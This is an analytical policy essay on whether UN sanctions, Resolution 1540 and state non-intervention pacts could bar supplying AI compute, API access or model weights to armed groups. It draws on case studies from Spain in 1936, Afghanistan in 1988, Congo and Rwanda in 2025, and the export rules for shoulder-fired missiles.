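Here the duty to prevent is explicit. A government that has never dealt with ISIL can still breach paragraph 1(a) by leaving its companies free to deal with the group. The word "ensure" also sets a stricter standard than the diligence required under customary law. The Security Council addresses states, not companies, so a cloud provider that serves a listed group breaks the law of its own country. Where no such law exists, the country itself is in breach of the paragraph. European Union regulations bind companies directly, without national legislation.

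The 2024 text sets no end date for the freeze or the arms embargo. The Council set a term for the Ombudsperson, the official who examines requests for removal from the list, and planned to review the Ombudsperson's mandate by 17 May 2027. A company's duty to refuse a listed group does not depend on that review.

### Does access to AI count as an economic resource?

In paragraph 6 of the 2024 resolution, the UN Security Council confirmed that the asset freeze applies to resources "of every kind", including those "used for the provision of Internet hosting and related services" in support of listed groups. The EU's regulation on ISIL and Al-Qaida has a matching clause. Neither text mentions AI, so lawyers could disagree about whether the clauses cover it.

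On the broad reading, renting out graphics processors is at least a "related service" to website hosting, because both let a customer run software on a company's computers for a fee. The words "including but not limited to" also show that the Council did not mean the list to be complete. API access fits less closely, because the customer sends requests to somebody else's model and need not store anything, but it too is a paid service that runs on the provider's machines.

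EU law defines economic resources as assets of every kind, tangible or intangible, which are not funds but can be used to obtain funds, goods or services. Rented processors fit that definition fairly well because a group could use them to mine cryptocurrency or rent them out again. An API account may fit it too, since access is also resold.

The narrow reading rests on the phrase "used for the provision of", which describes the resources that pay for hosting. On this reading, the clause covers a sympathiser who pays the bill for an ISIL website, but does not plainly cover the hosting itself. Other parts of the resolution support this view. In paragraph 28 the Council only "urges" states to be vigilant about terrorists' use of information technology, but in paragraph 34 it "decides" that they must promote vigilance among companies that make or sell explosives and bomb components. If the Council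 had wanted a binding rule for companies that sell computing, it could have used the same wording. States also enforce these rules with criminal penalties, which is a reason not to read the clause broadly.

In practice the two readings often lead to the same result, because somebody has to pay for the compute. If a listed group pays with its own money, the provider accepts funds that the law requires it to freeze. If a supporter pays, the supporter makes funds available for the group's benefit. Either way the transaction is unlawful, even if access to a processor is not itself an economic resource.

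The two readings differ on free accounts. When a propaganda team translates its statements with a free chatbot, neither the team nor a sympathiser pays for it. Under the narrow reading, the state then has nothing to freeze and no payment to stop, while under the broad reading the account itself is a benefit that the state must keep from the group. The broad reading seems closer to the purpose of the freeze, which is to deny listed groups resources in any form, but the text does not require it.

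A developer who publishes weights is less likely to be in breach under either reading, because making a model available to the whole world is hard to describe as making it available for the benefit of ISIL. A developer who sent a copy to someone he knew was acting for ISIL would be more likely to be in breach, because weights can be sold like other intangible assets.

The arms embargo in paragraph 1(c) could cover some cases that the freeze does not. The Yemen cell's requests to Claude for rocket guidance software would closely resemble requests for technical advice on military activities if a listed group had made them. The paragraph requires states to prevent the supply and does not make that duty depend on the supplier's knowledge, which would help answer a provider's objection that it sold a general service and did not know what the customer was building. However, the embargo depends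 on use, so it would cover a group's account only while the group used it for military work such as designing a rocket, and not for other tasks such as translating a sermon.

Both paragraphs apply to a state's nationals abroad, so the United States would still be responsible for an American engineer who helped a listed group while in a third country. It is less certain that they cover a foreign subsidiary of an American cloud company. The Council's wording on explosives expressly includes entities incorporated in a state's territory or subject to its jurisdiction. The freeze does not repeat those words, so a government could argue that the subsidiary is the responsibility of the country where it operates.

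All this assumes that governments carry out what the Council decides. The United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Its Resolve to Combat Terrorism* (2017) reports that the Council unanimously adopted an earlier version of the measures, while expressing "increasing concern" about poor implementation and insufficient reporting. At the same meeting, Egypt accused Qatar of supporting terrorists in Libya, Syria and Iraq. Seven years later, the Council again expressed increasing concern about the same four resolutions. A Council committee can identify cases of non-compliance and decide what to do about each, but states that ignore the measures face no automatic penalty.

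### Could Resolution 1540 reach model weights?

Resolution 1540 applies to anyone acting without a state's lawful authority, listed or not, so it covers more actors than the rules on ISIL and Al-Qaida. But it covers much less activity, because it concerns only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery.

The UN Security Council forbade states to give "any form of support" to non-state actors that try to make, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In a study for the SIPRI Yearbook 2007, Christer Ahlström interprets this to cover money, goods and technology as well as the weapons themselves. A state that knowingly gave a chatbot account to a group trying to grow a pathogen would surely be in breach, whether or not a chatbot counts as a weapon. States must also pass and enforce laws against attempts by non-state actors to make, acquire or use these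 weapons, and against assisting or financing such attempts.

It is harder to say whether the resolution obliges states to control model weights before any such group appears. States must secure "related materials", police their borders for them and control their export. The Council defined these as materials, equipment and technology that could help someone to design, develop, produce or use the weapons, and that are covered by relevant multilateral treaties and arrangements or national control lists. Weights could qualify as technology, and those of a model that can guide a user through the design of a pathogen could meet the first condition. They would then count as related materials only if a relevant treaty, arrangement or national list covered them.

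Ahlström points out that the Council never identified the treaties and arrangements it had in mind, or said whose national list counts. If any country's list counted for every state, the United States could create duties for the whole world by amending its export rules. If only a state's own list counts, a government can avoid the duty by leaving model weights off its list. The second interpretation is more plausible, since the Council called on states to develop national lists and did not tell them to adopt anyone else's. The duty would then change with national policy. The US Commerce Department, for example, put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind the rule.

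If a state did list weights, it would have to account for them and secure them in production, use, storage and transport. It could not do this once strangers had downloaded them, so to comply it would have to stop developers from publishing them. Sending a model abroad is an intangible transfer, in which no goods cross a border. Few governments were ready to control such transfers when the resolution was new. Ahlström reports that only 38 states told the Council's committee that they controlled them. That count is twenty years old and is weak evidence of what today's export laws cover.

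Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that AI-enabled weapons fall outside the resolution, because it covers three classes of weapon and mentions neither AI nor software. This is true of an attack drone that chooses its own targets. But the argument doesn't settle whether the resolution covers model weights. Weights could count as related materials only if they help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and Nicolini deliberately leaves that use of AI aside. The Yemen cell's missiles would probably fall outside the resolution too, because it covers only missiles and other uncrewed systems "specially designed" to deliver one of the three kinds of weapon, and Anthropic described no such plan.

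Many governments disliked the way the Council made these rules. It had usually used Chapter VII against a specific threat in a specific place, such as an invasion. In 2004 it imposed permanent duties on every state to deal with a general danger, after seven months of talks mostly among the permanent members. When other countries were allowed to comment, most of the delegations that spoke agreed with the aim, but most also had reservations about the Council acting as a legislature. Some objected that their parliaments would have to pass laws whose content they had no chance to debate.

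Ahlström did not think the resolution clearly exceeded the Council's powers. The Charter gives the Council wide discretion to decide what threatens the peace and leaves the list of possible measures open-ended. He thought the best test of whether states accepted such legislation was whether they carried it out. By the deadline in October 2004, 59 of the 191 members had reported on what they were doing to comply. Eighteen months later 62 still had not, most of them developing countries, and many of those may have had too few officials to do the work rather than been unwilling to do it. A Council decision on AI would meet the same objection, probably from some of the same governments.

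### Groups on no UN list

The ISIL and Al-Qaida list covers only groups associated with one of those two organisations. It therefore leaves out most rebel movements, and would not have included the contras or the Movement for the Liberation of Congo. The Security Council has imposed separate arms embargoes on particular conflicts, including Libya's, but only where its members could agree.

Resolution 1373 can apply to unlisted groups if they are terrorists, but governments disagree about which groups are. The United States has designated Hezbollah a terrorist organisation, while Iran arms it and regards it as a legitimate resistance movement. Both can claim to be complying with the resolution. Iran could give Hezbollah access to a model and deny that it was supporting terrorism, but it would still be accountable under the customary rule if the group used the model against another state's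 government.

For an ordinary insurgency, then, what the law requires depends mainly on who supplies the AI. Suppose the rebels who rent servers through a trading firm are on no UN list and the host government does not consider them terrorists. They want to plan ambushes with ordinary weapons, so Resolution 1540 does not apply. If the government arranged the rental, it has intervened in its neighbour's affairs. If it learned of the rental and let it continue, it may have tolerated the rebels' activities, though a court would want to know how much it knew and what it could have done. If the cloud company never asked who owned the firm, and the government never required it to ask, neither has clearly broken any international rule.

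## Have states kept promises not to support each other's rebels?

Sponsor states have mostly broken these promises. Germany and Italy went on arming Spain's rebels after agreeing in 1936 to send nothing. Pakistan kept the supply lines to the Afghan rebels open after promising in 1988 to close them. In 2025 Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo promised to stop backing armed groups against each other, and UN experts have since reported that both still do. In each case other governments knew about the cheating within months, but they were rarely willing and able to impose a penalty that the sponsor feared more than losing its rebels.

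### Spain, 1936

In July 1936 army officers, soon led by Francisco Franco, rose against the Spanish Republic. Britain and France feared that the war would spread, and by the end of August they had persuaded most of Europe to stay out of it. Twenty-seven states eventually took part in the Non-Intervention Agreement. It consisted of separate declarations in which each government said it would ban exports of arms, aircraft and warships to Spain. The ban applied to both sides, so the Republic, a recognised government that could normally have bought weapons abroad, lost most of its suppliers. The governments extended the ban to volunteers only in February 1937.

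A committee of the member states met in London from September 1936. It had no inspectors at first, and it considered complaints only from its own members, which did not include the Republic. When a member complained, the committee asked the accused government to explain, the government denied the charge, and the committee usually took no further action.

The committee began checking shipments in April 1937. Observers took up posts on Spain's land borders, and others boarded merchant ships bound for Spanish ports. British, French, German and Italian warships patrolled the coast. Germany and Italy were arming Franco, and their navies watched the coast held by his enemies. The patrols could report a suspicious ship but could not search it. Nobody checked aircraft that flew into Spain, or ships sailing under the flag of a country outside the agreement.

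The full scheme lasted about two months. In late May Republican aircraft bombed the German cruiser Deutschland, and German warships shelled the city of Almería in retaliation, killing about twenty civilians. Germany and Italy left the patrol in June, and the observers on the French and Portuguese borders stopped work that summer.

Hitler and Mussolini had agreed to help Franco within days of the rising, and they kept helping him after joining the agreement. Italy sent more than 70,000 troops during the war and called them volunteers. The Soviet Union told the committee in October 1936 that it would be no more bound by the agreement than the other members were, and it sent tanks and aircraft to the Republic. Polish officials and officers sold the Republic about $40 million worth of arms, mostly obsolete and overpriced by 20 to 30 percent. They hid their part better than the other countries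 did, using international brokers and paperwork that named buyers in Latin America. Historians have identified 54 shipments from Danzig and Gdynia.

Italy's role was public knowledge by March 1937, when the Republic's troops captured Italian soldiers and their papers at Guadalajara. The same month, the Italian ambassador told the London committee that he hoped no Italian volunteer would leave Spain before Franco had won. Britain and France did not act on this proof because they did not want a war with Germany and Italy over Spain.

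Italian submarines began sinking merchant ships in the Mediterranean in the summer of 1937. Nine states responded that September at a conference in Nyon, Switzerland, where they agreed that the British and French navies would hunt down submarines that attacked shipping. Their agreement called the attacks piracy and accused no one. Submarine attacks almost stopped, but arms and troops continued to reach Franco. Italy had already begun to suspend the submarine attacks before the conference met, so the agreement may not have been the only reason they declined.

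### Afghanistan and Pakistan, 1988

The Geneva Accords of 14 April 1988 gave the Soviet Union a way to leave Afghanistan. They included a non-interference agreement between Pakistan and the Soviet-backed government in Kabul. Each side promised not to support rebellion in the other's territory, and to prevent anyone on its own territory from sheltering, training, financing or arming people for that purpose. The agreement also covered the transport of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed as guarantors and agreed to respect these commitments themselves.

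The guarantors had not agreed to stop sending weapons. On the day of the signing, the United States declared that it kept the right to supply its side in Afghanistan for as long as the Soviet Union supplied the Afghan government, and that it would match any Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union went on arming the government, including with Scud missiles. American weapons for the rebels, the mujahideen, had to pass through Pakistan, so the United States could use its reserved right only if Pakistan broke its promise. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, wrote in his memoirs that Pakistan's president, Zia ul-Haq, had told Ronald Reagan he would lie about the shipments, as Pakistan had already done for eight years.

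The United Nations sent fifty military officers, based in Kabul and Islamabad, to monitor the accords. The border is more than 2,400 kilometres long. The officers could investigate complaints from either government and report on them, but they had no power to give orders. Afghanistan complained of training camps and arms depots in Pakistan and of men and weapons crossing the border. Pakistan complained of air raids and missile strikes. Many complaints arrived long after the event and concerned mountain areas where travel was unsafe, so the mission could seldom establish what had happened. It closed in March 1990, while the war continued.

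The same officers easily confirmed that the Soviet army had left. About half of its 100,000 troops were gone by mid-August 1988 and the rest by 15 February 1989, the date set in the accords. The Soviet Union wanted to leave and its withdrawing army was easy to see, while Pakistan wanted the mujahideen to win and could move their weapons at night.

### Congo and Rwanda, 2025

Rwanda's army backs M23, a Tutsi-led rebel group that has taken much of eastern Congo since 2021. Congo's army has worked with the FDLR, a Hutu group, some of whose members took part in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. The two countries' foreign ministers signed a peace agreement in Washington on 27 June 2025, and their presidents confirmed it there on 4 December.

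*Peace Agreement* (2025), recorded in the PA-X database of peace agreements, requires the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda to "immediately and unconditionally cease any state support" to armed groups, except where support is needed to carry out the agreement. Both states must also work to ensure that nobody on their territory plans, directs or finances hostile acts against the other. This second duty would apply if M23 used a rented server in Kigali to plan an offensive.

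The agreement between Congo and Rwanda is more explicit about the FDLR, which fights Rwanda, than about M23, which fights Congo. It calls for an "irreversible and verifiable" end to support for the FDLR. It refers to M23 as a party to separate talks with Congo in Qatar, and describes the withdrawal of Rwandan troops as the lifting of "defensive measures". Rwanda could therefore sign it without admitting that it had ever backed M23. The agreement also does not specify which other groups count as "associated" with the FDLR.

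A Joint Oversight Committee made up of Congo, Rwanda, the African Union, Qatar and the United States hears complaints. It tries to decide by consensus, so an accused state can delay a finding against itself. The committee was still meeting in April 2026, according to Nexus Media's *AU Committee Reviews DRC-Rwanda Peace Deal Progress, Backs Doha Talks* (2026). Congo and Rwanda were also supposed to hold monthly security meetings, but AllAfrica's *Un an après sa ratification, où en est l'accord de paix* (2026) reports that the last publicly confirmed one took place in September.

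The best evidence of breaches comes from a Group of Experts that is outside the agreement and reports to the Security Council. Varga, Zounmenou and colleagues (2025), in *Midterm report of the Group of Experts*, drew on eyewitnesses, intelligence sources and a senior M23 commander, and examined a radio taken from a Rwandan soldier. Their sources could tell Rwandan soldiers from M23 fighters by their equipment, discipline and accents. M23 insiders said the Rwandans "manage the front lines".

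The experts' estimates of Rwandan troop numbers rose after the agreement. About 6,000 Rwandan soldiers were in eastern Congo in January and February 2025, according to Africanews' *Eastern DRC tensions* (2025). Varga and colleagues put the number at 6,000 to 7,000 that November. Africanews (2026) reports a UN estimate of 14,000 to 18,000 for late December, and says the experts judged later troop movements to be routine rotations, not a withdrawal. M23 seized the city of Uvira on 10 December, six days after the presidents' ceremony, and left in January. Rwanda denies backing M23 or having troops in Congo.

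Congo has broken its promises as well. Its army publicly called on the FDLR to disarm in October 2025, but Varga and colleagues found that some officers and officials then reassured the group that they would keep working with it. The government was also paying $300,000 a month and flying weapons to the Wazalendo, militias that fight M23 on its behalf. Some FDLR fighters and commanders serve in Wazalendo units, according to IPIS's *Thorny issues risk jeopardising the US brokered peace deal*, so aid to one group can easily reach the other.

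Congo is supposed to neutralise the FDLR while Rwanda withdraws, but the two governments disagree about the order of the steps, so each can blame the other for its own failure. Most of the FDLR operates in areas held by M23 and the Rwandan army, where Congo's army cannot go. Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said in an interview republished in allAfrica's *Accord de Washington* (2026) that Rwanda's army controls five of the six main areas where the group is active. By her account, Rwanda's troops are preventing Congo from finishing the operation that Rwanda is waiting for.

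Unlike Britain and France in the 1930s, the United States has imposed penalties. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (2026) records that it put sanctions on Rwanda's army and several officials in March 2026. The United States had announced five rounds of sanctions by December. Rwanda still missed a July deadline to withdraw. In *Resolution 2825 (2026)*, the Security Council repeated its demand that Rwanda stop supporting M23 and that Congo's forces stop supporting the FDLR. Congo also sued Rwanda at the International Court of Justice, according to the Associated Press's *UN experts report widespread peace deal violations in eastern Congo* (2026).

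allAfrica's *Bilan mitigé des accords de Washington, un an après leur signature* (2026) reports that the Barometer of Peace Agreements in Africa, an independent monitoring project, put implementation of the Washington accords at 33.3 percent at the end of October 2026, down from 35 percent in July. In early December M23 took the town of Luvungi on its way back towards Uvira, and at least 6,000 people fled to Burundi.

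Kayikwamba Wagner says the sanctions prove that breaking the agreement has consequences. Onesphore Sematumba of the International Crisis Group, quoted in ABC News' *Congo's rebel violence rages on* (2026), says the sanctions did not bring peace, because the Americans had imposed the agreement on two governments that did not believe in it. Both may be right, because the sanctions hurt Rwanda's army but not enough to make it give up the territory.

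The United States is also not a neutral enforcer. In *Trump in Africa*, Eickhoff (2026) notes that the United States has aimed most of its penalties at Rwanda while expanding security cooperation with Congo, whose minerals it wants for American companies. Rwanda can therefore dismiss the sanctions as biased. Eickhoff also thinks American backing makes Congo's president more likely to seek a military solution.

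### How much support do rebels get from states?

State support for rebels is common. In 2001 Daniel Byman and colleagues, in RAND's *Trends in Outside Support for Insurgent Movements*, counted 74 insurgencies active since 1991 and found that state support had been important in 44 of them. Rebels also get help from wealthy individuals and emigrants, but SIPRI's *External support in civil wars and armed conflict* says such donors cannot match states' resources. AI may be an exception, because a wealthy supporter can buy a group the same AI account that an intelligence service would.

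The fullest data come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. UCDP recorded outside support to governments and rebels in every active conflict from 1975 to 2017 and sorted it into ten categories:

- troops
- access to infrastructure, or joint operations
- weapons
- materiel and logistics
- training and expertise
- funding
- intelligence
- access to territory
- other support
- support of unknown type

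None of the categories is specific to AI. A coder would probably classify a rented server as materiel or infrastructure, and a model that picks targets as intelligence.

Meier, Karlén and colleagues (2023) used the data in *External support in armed conflicts* and found that, over those decades, the number of outside supporters rose dramatically, a larger share of interventions went to the government's side, and direct military intervention became the main form of support, ahead of weapons or money. Rwanda's use of its army in Congo is an example of direct intervention. The shift toward governments limits what a pact could achieve, because a promise not to help rebels leaves a state free to help governments, as Turkey did in Libya.

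The Uppsala data record support for rebels but don't include promises to withhold it, so they cannot show by themselves whether pacts reduce support. A researcher would have to add the pacts, and could then compare the same two states before and after they signed, checking what else had changed between them at the time. This would be more useful than comparing rivals that signed a pact with similar rivals that did not. States usually sign such pacts because they are already arming each other's rebels, so the signatories would look worse than the other rivals even if the pacts did some good.

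According to SIPRI's summary of the research, outside support often makes a civil war longer and deadlier and a negotiated settlement less likely, so whether these pacts work matters to the people caught in the wars.

### Why do sponsors cheat?

Backing rebels is usually cheaper than fighting a war oneself. Congo pays the Wazalendo $3.6 million a year, very little for a force that holds part of the front line. Cheating can even pay for itself. Poland sold the Spanish Republic old weapons at a premium, and M23 smuggles minerals from the mines it controls into Rwanda. An account with an AI company costs less than any of this. But low cost can't fully explain the cheating, because Rwanda has sent thousands of its own soldiers, which is expensive and hard to hide. Rwanda says it is protecting itself from the FDLR, while Congo and the United States say it wants the minerals. Either aim could matter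 more to Rwanda than good relations with Washington.

Sponsors also expect to be able to deny what they do. Few people believed that the Italians in Spain were volunteers, but even an implausible denial gives other governments a reason not to act, and many want one. At Nyon, Britain and France did not name Italy, though they had little doubt that its submarines were sinking the ships. This also helped Britain and France, because Italy could stop the attacks without admitting to them.

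AI would make it easier for states to deny that they support rebels. The UN experts could identify Rwandan soldiers by their accents and equipment, but an API account looks much the same whether an intelligence officer or a sympathiser pays for it. A sponsor could also copy the Polish method and buy access through a broker in a third country.

Rivalry also weakens these promises, because enemies keep them only while each believes the other is doing the same. The Soviet Union would be bound in Spain only as far as the others were. The United States would show restraint in Afghanistan only if Moscow did, and Congo and Rwanda each wait for the other to move first. These positions are reasonable for a government that distrusts its rival. But weapons shipments are hard to see, so each side tends to assume the worst and prepare for it, which confirms the other's suspicions. Restraint in supplying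 AI would be even harder to observe.

A sponsor may also find it hard to drop a group it has built up. The group may seek another backer or turn against the sponsor, and the sponsor's other clients will notice that it abandoned an ally.

### When has restraint held?

Spain, Afghanistan and Congo might make non-interference agreements look less effective than they are, so a fair test has to include agreements that worked. Historians write about the agreements that failed in large wars, while promises that two governments quietly keep go unreported. All three wars also involved a sponsor that badly wanted its side to win.

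Iran had been arming Kurdish rebels in Iraq, but in Algiers in March 1975 the Shah agreed with Iraq to stop in return for a border more favorable to Iran along the Shatt al-Arab, the river that leads to the Gulf. Iran cut off the Kurds at once, and their revolt collapsed within weeks. The Shah had backed them to put pressure on Baghdad, and once Iraq had conceded the border, he had no more use for them. The agreement lasted until the end of the decade, when a new government in Tehran and Iraq's invasion of 1980 ended it.

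In September 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop sending weapons to Afghanistan from 1 January 1992, which they had not been willing to do in Geneva. The deliveries ended. By then their rivalry was over, the Soviet Union was falling apart, and neither government still cared much who ruled Kabul, so the agreement was only part of the reason the deliveries stopped.

Chad and Sudan are a better test, because the same two governments failed several times before they succeeded. In the 2000s, each armed rebels against the other while signing repeated agreements to stop. In 2008, rebels based in Sudan reached Chad's capital, and a few months later a Darfur group backed by Chad attacked the outskirts of Khartoum. Both presidents had now seen that arming each other's rebels could put their own capitals at risk. They made a new agreement in January 2010 and set up a joint force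 to patrol the border. That May, Chad turned back the leader of the Darfur group when he landed at the country's main airport. The agreement largely held for more than a decade.

The Chadian case suggests that the wording of a promise matters less than what the sponsors stand to lose. The earlier agreements had made similar promises, but by 2010 each government had reason to fear the other's rebels more than it valued its own. The joint patrols also helped, because each army could see some of what the other was doing.

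The general record remains poor when more cases are added, however. In the Nkomati Accord of 1984, South Africa and Mozambique promised not to harbour or support each other's armed opponents. Mozambique expelled most members of the African National Congress. South Africa kept supplying Renamo, the rebel movement in Mozambique, and in 1985 troops captured a Renamo base and found diaries that recorded the deliveries. Mozambique, the weaker state, kept its promise because it feared South Africa, which had no such fear of Mozambique.

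The objection is stronger for states that were never sponsors. Most of the 27 members of the Spanish agreement sent no troops and few or no weapons, but nobody counts them as successes, because most had no wish to intervene. British companies could have sold arms to Spain, and their government largely stopped them. France wavered, and at times let weapons cross its border to the Republic. Britain and France mainly had to police their own companies, as the United States and China would under an agreement on AI. The British record suggests that a government can do this when it wants to, at least for goods that have to go through a port.

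## Why did states agree to keep shoulder-fired missiles from armed groups but not small arms?

Around 2000, governments considered whether exporters should supply shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles and small arms only to other governments. They accepted this rule for the missiles but rejected it for small arms. The missiles threatened the exporters' own airliners, came from about twenty countries and had no civilian buyers. Small arms came from more than ninety countries, and hunters and collectors bought them legally.

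In late 2000, the United States opposed a rule that small arms be supplied only to governments, but proposed one for shoulder-fired missiles. The OSCE, Europe's main security organisation, adopted a document on small arms on 24 November. Small Arms Survey (2002), a yearbook on the arms trade, records that OSCE members had deleted a governments-only clause at the last moment, after the United States had called it unacceptable from the start. A week later, the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 states that coordinated their arms export controls, adopted the governments-only rule for missiles that the United States had proposed.

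### Stingers and airliners

A shoulder-fired missile is under two metres long and weighs around 20 kilograms, so one person can carry it in a golf bag. It can hit an aircraft at up to about 15,000 feet, according to the Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADS) Information Kit*. An airliner is most exposed just after take-off, when it is flying slowly on a predictable path.

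In the mid-1980s the United States itself gave Afghan rebels, the mujahideen, shoulder-fired Stinger missiles to use against Soviet aircraft. *Nonproliferation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the number in the hundreds, and other accounts put it above a thousand. The last deliveries came in 1988, and the CIA then spent years trying to buy the missiles back. In 1993 it asked for $55 million, more than five times the buyback programme's previous allocation, because other buyers were outbidding its agents at more than $100,000 a missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993).

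Nobody has published a firm count of the missiles that the CIA failed to recover. Rare Historical Photos, a popular history website, says that about 600 were still missing in 1996 and that some had reached Iran and North Korea. When Kabul fell in 2021, Washington Monthly (2021) was still reporting fears about missiles left over from the war in Afghanistan.

In November 2002 terrorists fired missiles at an airliner near Mombasa, Kenya, and missed. GAO describes this as the first such attack outside a conflict area. Over the next thirteen months the G8, the OSCE, the Asia-Pacific leaders and the Wassenaar states made or strengthened pledges on shoulder-fired missiles. The Asia-Pacific pledge mattered because it included China, which made the missiles but didn't belong to the Wassenaar group.

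### What the missile rules require

The Wassenaar states agreed their "Elements for Export Controls" in 2000, strengthened them in 2003 and amended them again in 2007. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018) gives the current text. Its main terms are:

- **Recipients:** exporters may supply only foreign governments or agents whom those governments have authorised, and senior officials must take the decision.
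- **Licences:** each transfer needs its own licence, so a company cannot ship under a general permit.
- **Brokers:** exporting governments will not use private brokers unless they have specifically authorised them.
- **Storage:** the recipient should count its missiles every month, watch the store around the clock and let nobody in alone. Where the design allows, it should keep missiles and firing mechanisms in separate places.
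- **Re-export and loss:** the recipient must ask before passing missiles on and must report any theft promptly. The 2007 text also lets the exporter check that the recipient is keeping its word, which may include inspecting the store.
- **Launch controls:** producers will build features into new designs that prevent unauthorised use, as the technology becomes available.

The rules also cover spare parts, software, technical data and training. Exporters promise to tell each other about armed groups trying to buy missiles and about governments that fail to guard them.

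The Elements are not legally binding, but a government can make them binding at home. Britain's licensing office refuses any application that conflicts with them, according to the Export Control Organisation's *Guidance on the export licensing of Man-Portable Air Defence Systems (MANPADs)* (2010). Under Britain's standing agreements with buyers, the buyers may not pass the missiles to non-state actors.

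The UN General Assembly extended the idea to all its members in December 2004, when it encouraged them to ban transfers of these missiles to "non-State end-users". It repeated the call in 2007. Neither resolution created a legal duty or a means of checking what states did.

### How the small-arms ban failed

In July 1998, at a meeting of 21 governments in Oslo, Canada proposed a global ban on supplying military small arms to non-state actors. The ban would have defined which state bodies could receive these arms and barred everyone else. Holtom recounts in *Prohibiting Arms Transfers to Non-State Actors and the Arms Trade Treaty* that several states and campaign groups objected because rebels against a repressive government might have no option but to fight.

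The idea returned in the draft of the UN Programme of Action on small arms, a set of voluntary measures that states negotiated in New York in July 2001. One clause committed exporters to supply small arms only to governments or government-authorised entities. African states pressed hardest for it. RFE/RL reported that Iran and several European Union countries also wanted such a limit.

John Bolton, the US under-secretary of state for arms control, rejected the clause on the first day. In his speech, published in International Information Programs' *Bolton's Remarks to UN Session on Small Arms & Light Weapons* (2001), he argued that the draft did not define small arms, so states could read the clause as outlawing legitimate trade in all firearms. He added that violent groups rarely bought through authorised channels and that many were getting weapons despite UN embargoes. His main objection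 was that the clause would prevent anyone from helping "an oppressed non-state group defending itself from a genocidal government".

Bolton's definition of small arms included shoulder-fired missiles, so in New York he was rejecting, for a wider class of weapons, the limit that the United States had secured for missiles seven months earlier. The previous administration had taken the same two positions, so the change of administration in between doesn't explain the difference.

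The conference's president, Camilo Reyes of Colombia, tried to move the clause to the preamble, where it would express only a belief about what governments should do. The United States refused that too. By the last night, delegates had settled everything except this clause and one on civilian gun ownership. The African states held out until about six in the morning on 21 July, then gave way in return for a public statement in which Reyes blamed the failure on "the concerns of one State".

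Only the United States blocked the agreement, but other states may have been glad that it did. Small Arms Survey notes that no other delegation sided with the United States on this clause, although many countries regularly exported arms to non-state groups. They could keep quiet because they knew the United States would not back down. Holtom reports a view that Iran, which publicly supported the clause, would probably have opposed it if the United States had given way. A vote in New York would therefore not have reliably shown how many governments meant to stop arming rebels.

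### Should states keep the freedom to arm the oppressed?

A governments-only rule usually allows a non-state group to receive arms if the state where it operates consents. Rebels could therefore legally receive weapons only if the government they are fighting agreed. *Firearm Possession by "Non-State Actors"*, an American paper opposing the ban, argues that it would have made it illegal to arm the Kurds and Shia of Iraq under Saddam Hussein.

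African governments replied from their experience of wars fuelled by such weapons. At the 2006 review conference, a Ugandan delegate said that transfers to insurgents escalated and prolonged conflicts and spread weapons further, according to the Arms Control Association's *The UN Process on Small Arms*. Rwanda called for a limit or a ban on such transfers at the same meeting, and the United States again refused. Uganda had itself supported Congolese rebels and Rwanda later backed M23, but their conduct also supports the delegate's point about the effects of arming insurgents.

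African states had themselves supplied arms to rebels whose cause they thought just. Holtom recalls that the Organisation of African Unity helped supply movements fighting colonial rule and apartheid, including the African National Congress. Few people would now say it was wrong to do so.

The American argument identifies real cases, but it supports an exception more than a general freedom to arm groups, because any sponsor can call its clients oppressed. Between 2003 and 2005, governments and campaigners discussed a compromise, which Small Arms Survey (2007) describes as a presumption against supplying unauthorised groups, with an international framework for "hard cases". Governments would still have had to agree on who decides which cases are hard. If the Security Council decided, a permanent member could veto help to the victims of its ally.

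The missile rule also shows that the United States did not treat the freedom to arm the oppressed as absolute. People whose government is bombing them need anti-aircraft missiles more than rifles. During the Syrian civil war, the United States gave some rebels anti-tank missiles but would not give them anti-aircraft missiles, although the Syrian air force was bombing the areas they held. It accepted the harm to the rebels because a stray missile could bring down an airliner somewhere else.

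### What the Arms Trade Treaty did

States argued again about whether to ban transfers to non-state actors while preparing the Arms Trade Treaty. Brazil, China, Cuba, India and the African Group were among those that asked for a ban. The United States said in July 2010 that blanket prohibitions were not appropriate, and the chairman left the ban out of his draft.

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in April 2013, also has no general ban on transfers to armed groups. It forbids a state to authorise a transfer if it would break a Security Council arms embargo, or if the state knows the weapons would be used in genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes. For other weapons exports, the state must weigh the risks, including terrorism, whether or not the buyer is a government. India abstained and complained that the text was weak on terrorism and non-state actors.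 The treaty doesn't make it lawful to arm another country's rebels, since the older rule against intervention still applies.

Some African states did agree on a ban among themselves. A West African convention of 2006 forbids all transfers of small arms to non-state actors that the importing state has not authorised, and a Central African convention of 2010 bars transfers to armed groups. These governments agreed to protect one another from rebels, which is easier than persuading a distant exporter to give up arming rebels as a tool of its foreign policy.

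Libya in 2011 shows how a sponsor could get around a rule that allowed arms supplies only to governments. France recognised the rebel council as Libya's legitimate government and then dropped weapons to the anti-Gaddafi side. Russia, China and India reportedly considered this a breach of the UN arms embargo. Under a governments-only rule, France could have argued that it was supplying a government.

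### Have the missile rules worked?

Armed groups still have shoulder-fired missiles. In 2004 GAO reported estimates of 500,000 to 750,000 missiles worldwide, with about 1 percent outside government control, and said that at least nine non-state groups had obtained some. *The Interagency MANPADS Task Force*, published by the State Department in 2020, lists 31 non-state actors that have them and 26 more that may. The two counts probably used different methods, so they do not prove that the number of groups tripled, but they give no sign that it fell.

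Shoulder-fired missiles are also a real danger to aircraft. The Arms Control Association's *MANPADS at a Glance* counts more than 50 attacks on civilian aircraft. About thirty were fatal, killing almost 1,000 civilians. Most of the attacks took place in active war zones.

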